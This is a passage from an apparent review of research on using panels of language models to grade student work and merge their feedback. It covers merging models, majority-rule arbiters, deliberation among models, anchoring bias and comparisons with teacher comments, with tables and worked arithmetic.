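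Gemini had the highest correlation but the second-worst index, so its scores may have followed roughly the right pattern while being too harsh or too lenient overall. Sunkavalli found a much clearer case with essays, where two models correlated equally well with human scores but differed from each other by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

### Did the merge grade like a human?

Agostini and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying patterns that account for much of the variation in a set of scores. The scores from six of the models and the merge followed one pattern, while those from the three experts and Gemini followed another.

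| Grader | Loading on the models' pattern | Loading on the experts' pattern | Variation that neither explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.31 | 32% |
| Merge by GPT-4o | 0.80 | None reported | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Negligible | 0.42 | 83% |
| Expert 1 | None reported | 0.52 | 71% |
| Expert 2 | None reported | 0.75 | 42% |
| Expert 3 | None reported | 0.64 | 60% |

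The merge followed the models' pattern more closely than GPT-4o did alone. Agostini and colleagues report no loading for the merge on the experts' pattern, which GPT-4o alone had followed to some extent. This suggests that GPT-4o took the other answers into account instead of repeating its own. But a summary of seven models' answers would naturally resemble the models, and including it in the analysis will have strengthened their pattern a little.

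Gemini mostly graded like neither group. The two patterns together explain only 17% of the variation in its scores, so its place among the humans is weak evidence that it graded as they did.

### The average that nobody calculated

The biggest gap in the experiment is that Agostini and colleagues didn't compare the merge with a plain mean or median of the same seven scores. The merge beat the average model, but a plain mean would probably have done so too. If $m_j$ is model $j$'s score and $h$ is the experts' average, then

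$$\left|\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j} m_j - h\right| \le \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j} \left|m_j - h\right|$$

The distance from the panel's mean to the experts' score is never greater than the models' average distance from it. Suppose the experts all give a plan 3 for critical reflection and the models give it 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The models are off by 0.57 points on average, but their mean is off by only 0.29, because the 4 cancels part of the error from the two low scores. If all the models are wrong in the same direction, the two distances are equal.

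The guarantee covers only the average gap, which is half of Trento's index, so the standard deviation could in principle get worse. Even so, beating the average model is very easy and can't show that a merging model adds anything. Kohli draws a similar distinction when discussing an influential earlier test that compared panels with the average individual judge. Panels naturally win that comparison, but it doesn't show whether they beat their best member.

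A plain mean of seven scores had another advantage at Trento. The experts' average was often a fraction, and a mean can get closer to a fraction than a grader who has to choose a whole number. If the experts averaged 2.67, for example, that grader would be off by at least 0.33.

The gap could be filled without new grading by calculating the panel's mean and median from the 1,225 criterion scores the seven models produced. Another useful test would be to have GPT-4o grade the plans again without seeing the panel's answers, to separate the effect of reading them from that of a second attempt. Corsi and colleagues later allowed part of this comparison for undergraduate work by combining the same three models' marks in four ways, including a plain mean and a median, but none used another model to merge the marks.

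### Later tests of merging models

The most direct later test comes from outside education, and the merging model performed badly in it. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o-mini's judgements of which of two AI-written answers was better, for 350 pairs with a known right answer. They had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each judgement against a seven-part rubric and kept only the high-scoring ones. The table shows how many of the kept judgements were correct.

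| How the two models' scores were combined | Correct judgements among those kept |
|---|---|
| No checking, all judgements kept | 61.7% |
| Independent scores, majority vote | 77.3% |
| Independent scores, weighted average | 75.6% |
| Scores after discussion, majority vote | 72.6% |
| Scores after discussion, merged by another model | 65.4% |

Results were about 7 percentage points worse when a merging model replaced the vote after the same kind of discussion. The researchers suspect information overload, since the merging model had to process the question, both answers, the original judgement and each panel member's assessment of it. GPT-4o had a similar amount of material to merge at Trento, with seven sets of scores, comments and suggestions for every plan. But the comparison with voting used models from 2024, and its percentages don't count the correct judgements that each method discarded.

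Merging models have done better when the panel's task is to solve problems. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), majority votes were competitive with merging models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, but a merging method did best on competition mathematics and a broad multiple-choice test. A written solution to a mathematics problem contains steps that a merging model can check, so it can sometimes recognize a correct answer that only a minority of the panel gave. A comment that a group's reflection "could be more thorough" gives it much less to check. Merging might therefore help more with factual criteria, such as whether a plan includes a timetable, than with critical reflection.

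*Evolution of AI in Education* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o system got better results on essays than single models did. In that system, a lead model combined separate reports on content and language. Like the Trento experiment, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of merging from the benefit of having several opinions.

For now, the evidence favours calculating the score with a fixed rule and using a merging model only for the comments. A plain mean isn't necessarily the best rule, because it lets an unreliable judge shift the result as much as a reliable one. *AGORA* (2026) makes this point and proposes a statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from the scores alone and reduces the influence of the weaker judges. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to weight the judges differently for each item, using the probabilities that each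 judge assigned to the possible scores. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was on average 0.079 higher than that of a method that weighted all judges equally, although the best method varied with the task and the judges.

One weight per model would not have been enough in the Trento experiment, because Qwen2 was the best model on three criteria and the worst on the other two. Lowering its weight on every criterion would have protected the scores for critical reflection from its errors but made those for teaching strategies less accurate.

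## Arbitration and discussion among the models

At Trento, GPT-4o merged seven assessments with no rule for handling disagreements. Two later systems, both used on real university work, have a procedure for this. In the Romanian system, an arbitrating model follows the panel's majority and uses its own judgement only when there is no majority. In the New York University system, the panel members read one another's assessments and may change their scores before a final model writes the grade.

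### A majority rule with a fallback

In *EvalCouncil*, Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2025) graded 428 answers from two courses. In computer networking, 26 students each answered 8 questions, such as calculating a subnet address or matching protocols to their functions. In machine learning, 22 students each answered 10 open questions. Half the questions were technical and half called for an argument, for instance about facial recognition in public places.

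The panel consisted of four small open models from 2023 and early 2024: Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Zephyr 7B and OpenHermes. Each model received the question, a reference answer, the rubric and the student's answer, and scored the student's answer on four criteria from 1 to 10. For technical questions, the criteria were accuracy, clarity, completeness and terminology. If a student picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the system capped every panel score at 2, so a clearly written wrong answer couldn't earn a good mark.

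A fifth model, Llama 3, arbitrated. It first graded the answer against the same rubric, then looked at the panel's four scores. If at least three of them fell within a band of one point either way, it was to adopt their consensus. Otherwise it considered both its own score and the panel's, and justified the result in a sentence or two.

| Panel's scores | Do three fall within the band? | Grade under the rule | Plain mean | Median |
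|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 7, 3 | Yes: 8, 8 and 7 | About 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 9, 7, 5, 3 | No | Llama 3 decides | 6 | 6 |

In the first example, the 3 has no effect on the grade. That is good if the fourth model misread the answer, but bad if it was the only model to detect a serious mistake. In the second example, nobody can predict the grade from the scores, because no formula sets the weight of Llama 3's own score. If that score is 4, Llama 3 could reasonably settle on 4, 5 or 6.

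Llama 3 needed the fallback for only 11 of the 428 answers, because three scores fell within the band for all the others. The experiment therefore shows very little about how well a model resolves a real dispute. With a stricter band of half a point, 57 answers would have lacked a majority.

### How far the panel members disagreed

Anghel and colleagues measured disagreement by the mean pairwise difference, which is the average gap between two panel members' scores for the same answer. With $k$ models and scores $s_1$ to $s_k$, it is

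$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert s_i - s_j\rvert$$

Four models form six pairs, and for scores of 8, 8, 7 and 3 the gaps between the paired scores are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which average 2.7. For scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, the average gap is 3.3. The models therefore disagree nearly as much in the first set as in the second, although the first counts as settled under the rule.

| | Computer networking | Machine learning |
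|---|---|---|
| Answers | 208 | 220 |
| Mean pairwise difference, median answer | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mean pairwise difference, average answer | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Answers with four identical scores | 25% | 9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Arbiter's average distance from the panel mean | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Arbiter's average distance from the human grade | 1.94 | 0.85 |
| Arbiter within one point of the human grade | 53% | 76% |

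The average gaps between models were similar in the two courses, but alpha was much higher in networking. Alpha rises when the work varies more in quality, and networking had many perfect answers and many very poor ones. Students often left three of its eight questions blank, and the models' agreement on the lowest mark for a blank answer counts towards alpha even though it takes no judgement. The cap on wrong multiple-choice answers probably raised alpha too, because it forced the models' scores closer together.

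Twenty-eight answers had a mean pairwise difference of 2 or more. Only 11 answers lacked a majority, so at least 17 of the 28 had one. A teacher who reviewed only the answers without a majority would miss most of the serious disagreements.

### An arbiter that departed from its rule

One networking grade was 9 points away from the panel mean. On a scale from 1 to 10, this can happen only if all four panel members gave one extreme and the arbiter gave the other. Under the rule, Llama 3 should have adopted the panel's unanimous score.

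It wasn't the only such case. About 5% of the networking grades, roughly ten, were more than 4.2 points from the panel mean. A grade taken from three scores within the band can be at most 3.25 points from the mean of all four, and only five networking answers lacked a majority. So the arbiter must have broken the rule several times, unless the records contain errors. Anghel and colleagues link the large gaps to answers on which the panel disagreed, but that can't explain a gap of 9. If Llama 3 received the rule as an instruction, it may have failed to follow it. A few lines of code would have applied the majority rule every time and left the model to decide only the cases without a majority.

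Anghel and colleagues also compared the arbiter with OpenHermes, the best single model. OpenHermes was closer than the arbiter to the panel mean in networking (an average distance of 0.40 versus 0.81) and about equally close in machine learning (0.32 versus 0.33). But OpenHermes's own scores made up a quarter of that mean, and leaving them out increases its distances by a third, to 0.53 in networking and 0.43 in machine learning. With this correction, OpenHermes is probably still closer than the arbiter in networking, but not in machine learning.

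The arbiter had an advantage too, because it was supposed to base its grade on the panel's scores. Closeness to the panel mean is a poor test of either model anyway, because the mean itself would be at a distance of zero and beat them both even if it were wrong.

Closer agreement within the panel did not mean greater accuracy, which is better tested against the human grades. The panel agreed more closely in networking than in machine learning on almost every measure, yet the arbiter's networking grades were more than twice as far from the human grades. Some of this gap may come from the times the arbiter overruled the panel. The difficulty of the networking questions also mattered. The arbiter was within one point of the human graders 67% of the time on the questions where they disagreed least, but only 36% of the time where they disagreed most. In machine learning, the figure was 76% regardless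 of how much the human graders disagreed.

Anghel and colleagues describe the human graders inconsistently, as one instructor per course in one passage and as two independent graders elsewhere. They also don't compare the panel's mean or OpenHermes with the human grades, so it is unclear whether the arbiter brought the grades closer to human judgement than a simple average would have.

### New York University's oral-exam council

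The New York system grades oral exams. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes its use in an undergraduate course on managing AI products, with 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. A voice agent questioned each student about their own project and a case study, for an average of 22 minutes in the first cohort and 30 in the second. Three models then graded the transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria: problem framing, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication.

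1. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each score the transcript independently and support every score with a quotation from it.
2. In the deliberation round, each model receives the other two models' complete assessments, including their scores, reasons and quotations. It may change its own scores or keep them, but must justify either decision with evidence from the transcript. The other models appear only as "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", so that a model can't defer to a well-known name.
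3. A Claude model acts as chair. It reads all six assessments and writes the final score for each criterion, the total out of 20 and a feedback report.

Only Gemini changed on the panel between cohorts, from version 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. The table shows how closely the three models agreed before and after the deliberation round.

| | 2025, before | 2025, after | 2026, before | 2026, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
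| All three models give the same criterion score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Scores differ by two points or more | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha for criterion scores | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Gemini's average total minus Claude's | +3.3 | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 |

Before discussion, Gemini graded more leniently than the other models in both cohorts, and discussion only partly closed the gap. Afterwards, Claude and GPT-5 gave almost identical totals, with an alpha of 0.97 in the first cohort and 0.99 in the second, so nearly all the remaining disagreement involved Gemini. Ipeirotis and Rizakos still kept Gemini because they believe a lenient model makes the stricter ones support their deductions with evidence. They didn't test whether the grades would have been worse without it.

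On average, the chair's total was within half a point of the mean of the three revised totals. In the second cohort, the chair accounted for about two-thirds of the grading cost, which came to roughly $0.96 per exam. Averaging the three totals would have given almost the same grade for free, so the money spent on the chair mainly paid for written feedback.

### Higher agreement, same average

In the first cohort, discussion barely changed the panel's average grade. The "after" column below shows the starting averages adjusted by the average changes that Ipeirotis and Rizakos report. The last column shows what the averages would have been if every model had moved 65% of the way towards the panel's mean.

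| | Average total before | Average total after | Change | Change from a 65% move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 16.3 | 15.0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | 14.0 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude | 13.0 | 13.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Panel mean | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 | 0 |

Ipeirotis and Rizakos write that the council was "useless" without deliberation because Gemini's average was so far from Claude's. But a plain mean of the first scores would have given the class the same average grade as deliberation did, though deliberation may still have raised some students' grades and lowered others. A severity correction could have removed the average gap between the models without discussion.

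The same arithmetic explains why alpha can rise so much. Suppose each score $s_i$ moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the panel mean $m$:

$$s_i' = m + (1-\lambda)(s_i - m)$$

The mean stays the same, and the squared gaps between the models are multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^2$. With $\lambda$ at 0.65, they fall by 88%. If the models had moved their criterion scores this way without rereading the transcript, the first cohort's alpha would have risen from 0.52 to roughly 0.92, compared with the actual figure of 0.86.

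Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence that a score is right than agreement between independent graders. When three people reach the same score separately, each score is some evidence for the others, but once they have read one another's reasons, a shared score may reflect one persuasive mistake. Discussion likewise raises the correlation between the models' errors, so three revised scores may provide little more information than one. The score they agree on can still be as good as the original average, but the closeness of the three scores no longer shows how certain it is.

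In a sample exam from NYU Stern's *Viva*, the current version of the system, the three models first gave a student 2, 3 and 2 for experimentation, then all gave 2 after discussion. The median and the majority vote were already 2, so the discussion only removed the sign that one model had scored the answer differently. Viva shows instructors both sets of scores, and grades remain proposals until an instructor releases them, but its automatic warning depends on how far apart the models are after the discussion. More than 1,000 students have now taken an exam with Viva.

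### Reasoned revision or anchoring

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to drift towards it, even if it's irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that they can't rule it out here, but they think the models mostly changed their scores for good reasons.

Their best evidence is the content of the discussions. In one exam from the second cohort, a model lowered its score for problem framing after a peer pointed out that the student had ignored second-order effects. It also lowered its score for communication after both peers mentioned rambling answers. It kept its scores on two other criteria. One peer proposed a heavy deduction because the student had estimated 60 instead of 62.5 in mental arithmetic, and the model replied that the estimate showed enough understanding. The other peer claimed that the student had said nothing about governance,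 and the model cited a passage in which the student proposed referring problems to in-house lawyers. Splitting the difference would not explain why the model changed two scores and kept the other two.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos also point out that Gemini, the most lenient model, changed its scores the most. This is much weaker evidence, because if every model moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean, the one that starts furthest away will move furthest. The 65% rule predicts the changes to within about 0.1 of a point. Reasoned changes could produce the same pattern, so the averages can't distinguish the two explanations.

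The quotations also do not establish whether the models were responding to the evidence or to their peers' scores. The prompt required every model to justify its decision with evidence from the transcript, so a model influenced mainly by its peers' scores would also have produced a quotation. A long oral exam usually contains something to support either a 2 or a 3. The exchange about the lawyers is more convincing, because the model corrected a factual claim, but it is one example that the researchers selected.

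Controlled experiments show that irrelevant earlier scores can affect the scores models give. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 short texts from 0 to 5. In some calls, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03.

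Simple remedies didn't work reliably. On one text, Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion separately before scoring, and the shift grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. With a warning to ignore the note, it was 0.46. The warning did help when GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into three categories. A note with a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the note was present.

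This differs somewhat from what happened in New York. The note mentioned a revision as well as a score, so the score may not have caused the whole effect. More importantly, the New York models saw genuine scores with reasons attached. Moving towards a competent grader's score is sensible, just as averaging is, but if the models do only this, their discussion adds nothing that averaging wouldn't.

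Different models may also react differently to the same peers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), Mistral 7B rated an identical answer higher when the peers shown alongside it were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while some other models did the reverse. A model's earlier grading in the same chat can also affect its grades. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* compared grading student assignments independently with grading them in one continuous chat. For one order of assignments, the intraclass correlation between the two sets of grades was only 0.37. Independent grading identified the weakest assignments with a hit rate of 42%, compared with 33% and 25% for the two chat orders.

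A fairly cheap experiment could test whether models change their grades because of their peers' arguments or because they anchor on their peers' scores. The models could receive the arguments with the scores removed or altered. If their grades followed the altered scores, anchoring would be the better explanation. Another group of models could grade the transcript a second time without seeing their peers' arguments or scores, to show how much of the change comes from grading twice.

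### Whether discussion makes scores more accurate

*Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, discussion does not change a model's expected belief in the right answer from one round to the next (in mathematical terms, the belief is a martingale). Individual models change their minds, but moves towards the right answer and away from it balance out on average. If these assumptions hold, the benefit of using several models comes mainly from the vote rather than the discussion.

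The assumptions don't always hold. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), the result requires a model's belief to match the average belief of the models it hears from. A rival theory describes conditions under which discussion beats a majority vote. In grading, discussion seems most likely to help when one model has noticed something the others can check, such as the passage about the lawyers. If the models have all read the same passage and differ over whether it is "good" or "excellent", they have much less to discover.

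Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested discussion among models against human ratings, using the same three model families as the New York council. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored 200 short Persian literary texts for six qualities, and five people rated the same texts. The table shows the rank correlations between the models' combined scores and the human averages.

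| Quality | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Elaboration | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Emotion | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Creativity | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Attractiveness | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Discussion did better on five of the six qualities, but never by more than 0.06, and Modarres and colleagues consider the differences negligible. Asking the models to give reasons for their scores didn't improve agreement with the human raters either. The texts were often a single sentence long, so they contained much less evidence to discuss than a 30-minute exam.

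In the meta-judge experiment by Li, Mohamud and colleagues, described earlier, a majority vote picked out correct judgements less reliably after discussion than with independent scores. None of these tests used student work, but so far they give little reason to expect that discussion makes grades more accurate.

### Human grades in New York

Ipeirotis and Rizakos collected human grades only informally. The instructor and a teaching assistant independently graded all 36 exams in the first cohort. The instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient of the three models. But after reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores.

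This comparison doesn't clearly favour the council. If the instructor's first grades were the right standard, discussion moved Gemini away from it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest that the instructor was too generous, partly because the course had spent too little time on some topics. That may be true, but the instructor changed position after seeing the models' scores and arguments, so anchoring may have played a part here too. They publish no figures for how closely the human grades matched the models' grades or each other.

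Only two students asked for a regrade, and neither gained any points. This is weak evidence that the grades were accurate, because students who receive too high a grade have no reason to complain. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that high agreement among the models doesn't establish validity, and that a proper test would need experts to regrade a random sample of exams without seeing the existing grades.

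In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a model examined students by text chat and built up their grades during the conversation. When Claude Fable 5 regraded 40 finished transcripts from scratch, it gave the same grade only 35% of the time and came within one level 80% of the time. The two researchers then each regraded ten transcripts without seeing the machine's grades. One was lenient and the other, who had written the rubric, was stricter. The original grades were at the lenient end, apparently because the examining model gave too much credit for points that its own detailed follow-up questions had drawn out.

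### One model as a whole review board

A cheaper form of discussion uses a single model in several roles, so it isn't strictly a panel. Rytilahti, Kaila and Ingman tried this on a Python course at the University of Turku in Finland, in *Large Language Model Performance in Automatic Assessment on an Introductory Programming Course*. GPT-4o played all three members of a grading board. It first graded each submission as the reviewer, then read that review as the commenter and could change the score. Lastly, as the chair, it read everything and gave the final mark.

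Teachers had given each student one mark out of 20 for each week's two assignments. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave exactly the same mark.

| Week and task | Submissions | Reviewer | Commenter | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Completing simple programs | 312 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| 2: Finding and fixing errors | 340 | 39.6% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| 3: Planning and extending programs | 224 | 35.2% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
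| 4: Writing graphics programs | 173 | 44.5% | 62.4% | 62.5% |

Across all four weeks, the share of marks that exactly matched the teacher's rose from 43% for the reviewer to 55% for the commenter, and the chair added almost nothing. The share within one point of the teacher's mark rose only from 68% to 72%.

Most of the improvement probably came from the commenter's greater leniency. The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the submissions, and these account for nearly nine in ten of the extra exact matches. The reviewer was too strict and gave full marks to only about half of these submissions, while the commenter gave them to about two-thirds. Raising the reviewer's marks a little might have achieved much of the same result. The first-week marks hardly changed, so a second look doesn't always help.

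The researchers' software doubled the curly brackets in students' programs, and GPT-4o, as reviewer, sometimes took off marks for this even though the prompt told it not to. Rytilahti and colleagues estimate that this explains only a small part of the difference. The model also made mistakes about Python, such as wrongly claiming that converting the text "+2" to a whole number would cause an error. Running the program would have settled the question better than asking the same model again.

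The board improved on its first reviewer, but a stronger single model outperformed the board. Rytilahti and colleagues gave 100 of the first week's submissions to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, in a single call.

| | GPT-4o as reviewer | GPT-4o board | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the teacher | 51% | 53% | 67% |
| Within one point | 61% | 62% | 76% |
| Within four points | 93% | 96% | 93% |

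The board made slightly fewer large errors than o1-preview and was far cheaper at the time, at about 2 cents per assignment for all three roles compared with about 42 cents. The researchers didn't try o1-preview as a board, or compare the GPT-4o board with an average of three independent GPT-4o gradings. Either test would help to show whether the roles were useful.

*Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) reports a similar result for essays. Adding graded examples to a single grader's prompt raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.57 to 0.72. Dividing the grading among several agents, with graded examples in their prompts too, raised it to 0.75, a gain about one-fifth as large.

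## Combining written comments for students

Seven comments can't be averaged the way seven scores can. If one model describes a group's learning objectives as clear and another describes them as impossible to measure, a comment halfway between the two would not be true. Voting doesn't work well either, because the most useful point may appear in only one model's comments. A teacher also can't simply pass all the feedback on, because there is too much of it. The Trento panel, for example, produced 35 comments and seven lists of suggestions for each lesson plan.

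So a merging model has to write new comments, as the chair model does in the New York oral exams.

### What the merging model has to do

Combining the comments starts with sorting them by criterion. This is easy if every model fills in the same table, but the general suggestions at the end of an assessment don't belong to any particular criterion. For example, a remark that a classroom debate needs more structure could come under teaching strategies or the plan of activities.

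The next step is to remove repeats without losing distinctions. If five models generate comments that the objectives are vague, students need to read that point only once. But "make the objectives measurable" and "link the objectives to the activities" should stay separate because they require different work, even though they sound similar.

To settle contradictions, the merging model needs the student's text and the rubric as well as the comments. Without the text, it can only count how many models are on each side. The merging prompt in *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a system for grading practice essays for the GRE (an American graduate admissions exam), includes the essay and tells the model to balance the graders' opinions. This is reasonable when graders differ over how good an argument is, but not when they differ over a fact, such as whether the essay has a conclusion,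 because only one side can be right.

Each comment should also keep its evidence, such as a short quotation from the student's work. "You give no time for the debate in step 4" is more useful than "the plan could be more detailed", and summarising can easily turn the first into the second. A simple program can check that every quotation appears in the student's text, which would catch invented quotations but not misreadings. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people judged about 24% of GPT-4's feedback on project reports to be made up.

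Finally, the comment has to match the score. If a fixed rule calculates the score, the merging model needs that score and the rubric's description of that level as input. Jordan and colleagues had the merging model decide the score as well, and its scores agreed better with human scores than an average of the separate trait scores did. But each trait score covered a different quality, such as grammar or organisation, so they didn't test averaging several scores for the same quality.

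This work can be split among several model calls. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that comments on researchers' reviews of conference papers. Two calls each write a list of comments, a third merges the lists, a fourth removes anything inaccurate, unclear or trivial, and a fifth formats the result. Automatic tests then check, among other things, that the comments are constructive and don't just repeat the review. If the comments fail these tests twice, the system sends nothing.

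### An invented example

Suppose three models assess a group's critical reflection on its redesigned lesson.

| Model | Score | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Good reflection on why the lecture had to go |
| B | 3 | Clear reasons, linked to the objectives |
| C | 1 | The plan contains no critical reflection |

The median is 3. A model that merged the comments only by balancing them might write that the reflection is good but partly missing, which would not help the student.

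Instead, it should look in the plan. Suppose it finds this sentence in the timetable: "We replaced the lecture with a debate because our objective is for every pupil to defend a position." Model C was wrong, perhaps because it was looking for a separate section. The merged comment could be: "You explain why a debate suits your objective better than a lecture. This reasoning is hard to find in the timetable, so give it its own heading, and explain your other changes too." The score stays at 3, and the student still gets useful advice from Model C's mistake.

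Now suppose the timetable says only "We replaced the lecture with a debate." Models A and B have mistaken a description of the change for a reason for it. The reflection deserves a 1 under the Trento rubric, but the median is still 3, so an accurate comment would contradict the mark. The merging model should send this criterion to the teacher, with the passage and all three comments.

### What the Trento models wrote

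Agostini and Picasso analysed the comments that the seven models of 2024 wrote on the 35 lesson plans. They used a coding scheme by Hughes, Smith and Creese with four main categories: praise, critique, advice and questions. For each assessment, GPT-4o recorded whether each type of comment appeared. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the seven models.

| Type of comment | Share of a model's assessments |
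|---|---|
| General praise | 100% |
| Recognition of progress | 34–57% |
| Correction of errors | 0–14% |
| Critique of content | 14–86% |
| Critique of approach or structure | 74–100% |
| Specific advice on this plan | 86–100% |
| General advice on this plan | 80–91% |
| Advice for future work | 43–77% |
| Questions to the students | 14–34% |

The models frequently gave advice, partly because the prompt asked for suggestions. It didn't ask for questions, and a teacher who wants more of those could probably get them by adding that request to the prompt.

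The differences between models may be a reason to merge their comments. GPT-4o criticised the content of 8 plans, while Gemini, Mistral Large and Qwen2 each criticised 30. GPT-4o also did the merging, so the benefit depends on whether it kept the other models' criticisms. Agostini and Picasso didn't code the merged comments, so their study doesn't show whether it did.

The coding is also questionable. GPT-4o coded its own comments as well as the other models', and Agostini and Picasso report no human check of its decisions. It didn't obviously favour its own comments, which covered the fewest types overall, but it seems to have applied the categories inconsistently. It counted Qwen2's remark that an objective should be more specific as correcting an error, but a very similar remark by Gemini as a critique of content. The low figures for error correction may partly reflect how GPT-4o separated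 these two categories.

Some of the text contradicts the tables. According to the text, 51% of GPT-4o's assessments and 18% of Llama's included advice for future work, but the table has 63% and 51%. The 18 is apparently the number of Llama's 35 assessments that included such advice, mistaken for a percentage. The text also ranks Mistral Large first for critique of approach, although Gemini's figure is higher.

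Finding that feedback contains a certain type of comment doesn't show that the comment is correct. A model that criticised a good objective would get the same credit as one that found a real fault.

### Whether merging improves comments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared merged comments from several different models with both a single model's comments and a teacher's comments on accuracy, usefulness or students' revisions. The closest studies each lack part of that comparison.

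Jordan and colleagues compared merged comments with those from a single prompt, but their "panel" was one model in five roles. They had another model, o4-mini, choose between each version and a commentary written by people. For Gemma 3 12B, the base model with the best scoring results, o4-mini preferred the model's comments this often:

| Quality | Single prompt | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the essay | 71% | 71% |
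| Pointing out weaknesses | 58% | 80% |
| Pointing out strengths | 67% | 53% |
| Specific, usable advice | 94% | 100% |
| Overall help to the student | 92% | 100% |

o4-mini judged the merged comments to be better on weaknesses and worse on strengths, but it was a poor judge. On 12 pairs that the researchers also judged, its chance-corrected agreement with them averaged 0.14, compared with 0.58 between two of the researchers. For advice and overall help, agreement was 0, which is what a judge gets by always choosing the same side. The merged comments also sometimes mentioned the other "expert graders", a reference that would mean nothing to a student.

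Thakkar and colleagues tested their system in a randomised trial at ICLR, a large AI conference. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of those not selected to receive any. Researchers comparing the versions blind found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. This shows that merged comments can be useful enough to act on. But the reviewers weren't students, and the system used only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trial also compared merged comments with no comments, so it didn't measure what merging added.

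In *AICoFe Demo* (Becerra, Palma and colleagues, 2026), three different models write comments, but a teacher selects, edits and combines their sentences. The models see only the scores and remarks that teachers and classmates gave the students' oral presentations, not the presentations themselves. Students in a trial with 65 participants rated the final comments at about 9, apparently out of 10, for both coherence and usefulness, but they had no other comments to compare them with.

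Another option is to improve one draft instead of merging several. *From First Draft to Final Insight* (2025) proposes a system that writes feedback, evaluates it and rewrites it. But extra processing doesn't always help. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared increasingly expensive ways of producing feedback on statistics and found that a carefully worded prompt without examples gave the best results for its cost.

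### One model's comments compared with a teacher's

The evidence is better for comments from single models. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants comment on students' explanations of short programs. Three researchers, who didn't know who had written each comment, rated the comments out of 10 on qualities such as giving clear guidance without giving away the answer. The model averaged 8.5 and the assistants 7.9, but individual assistants ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and two beat the model. When o1 rated the same comments, it favoured its own. The students never received the comments, so the study doesn't show whether the comments would have helped them.

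*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 economics students. Teaching assistants either wrote comments alone or received a model's suggestions, which they could accept, edit or ignore. With the suggestions, students' revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the quality of the first draft. The suggestions made no significant difference to a later test of what students had learned, and they saved the teaching assistants no time.

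A model using the same procedure that produced the suggestions also scored the essays. Students may therefore have improved most on the points the scoring model checked. An expert who reviewed 60 essays for Lu and colleagues agreed with 85% of the model's decisions on individual rubric items. This makes the result more credible but doesn't rule out that bias.

*Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria et al., 2026) reports a study in which 47 groups of trainee teachers at the University of Padua received comments on their projects from o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 or their instructors. After the groups revised their projects, average marks rose from 23.8 to 27.7 out of 30, with no significant difference between the three sources of comments. But 91% of the groups finished with at least 27, which left little room for a difference to appear. Because every group received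 comments, the study also can't separate the effect of the comments from that of a second attempt. Repeating the study with added groups that receive merged comments, preferably on a harder project, would provide much of the missing comparison.

### What teachers comment on

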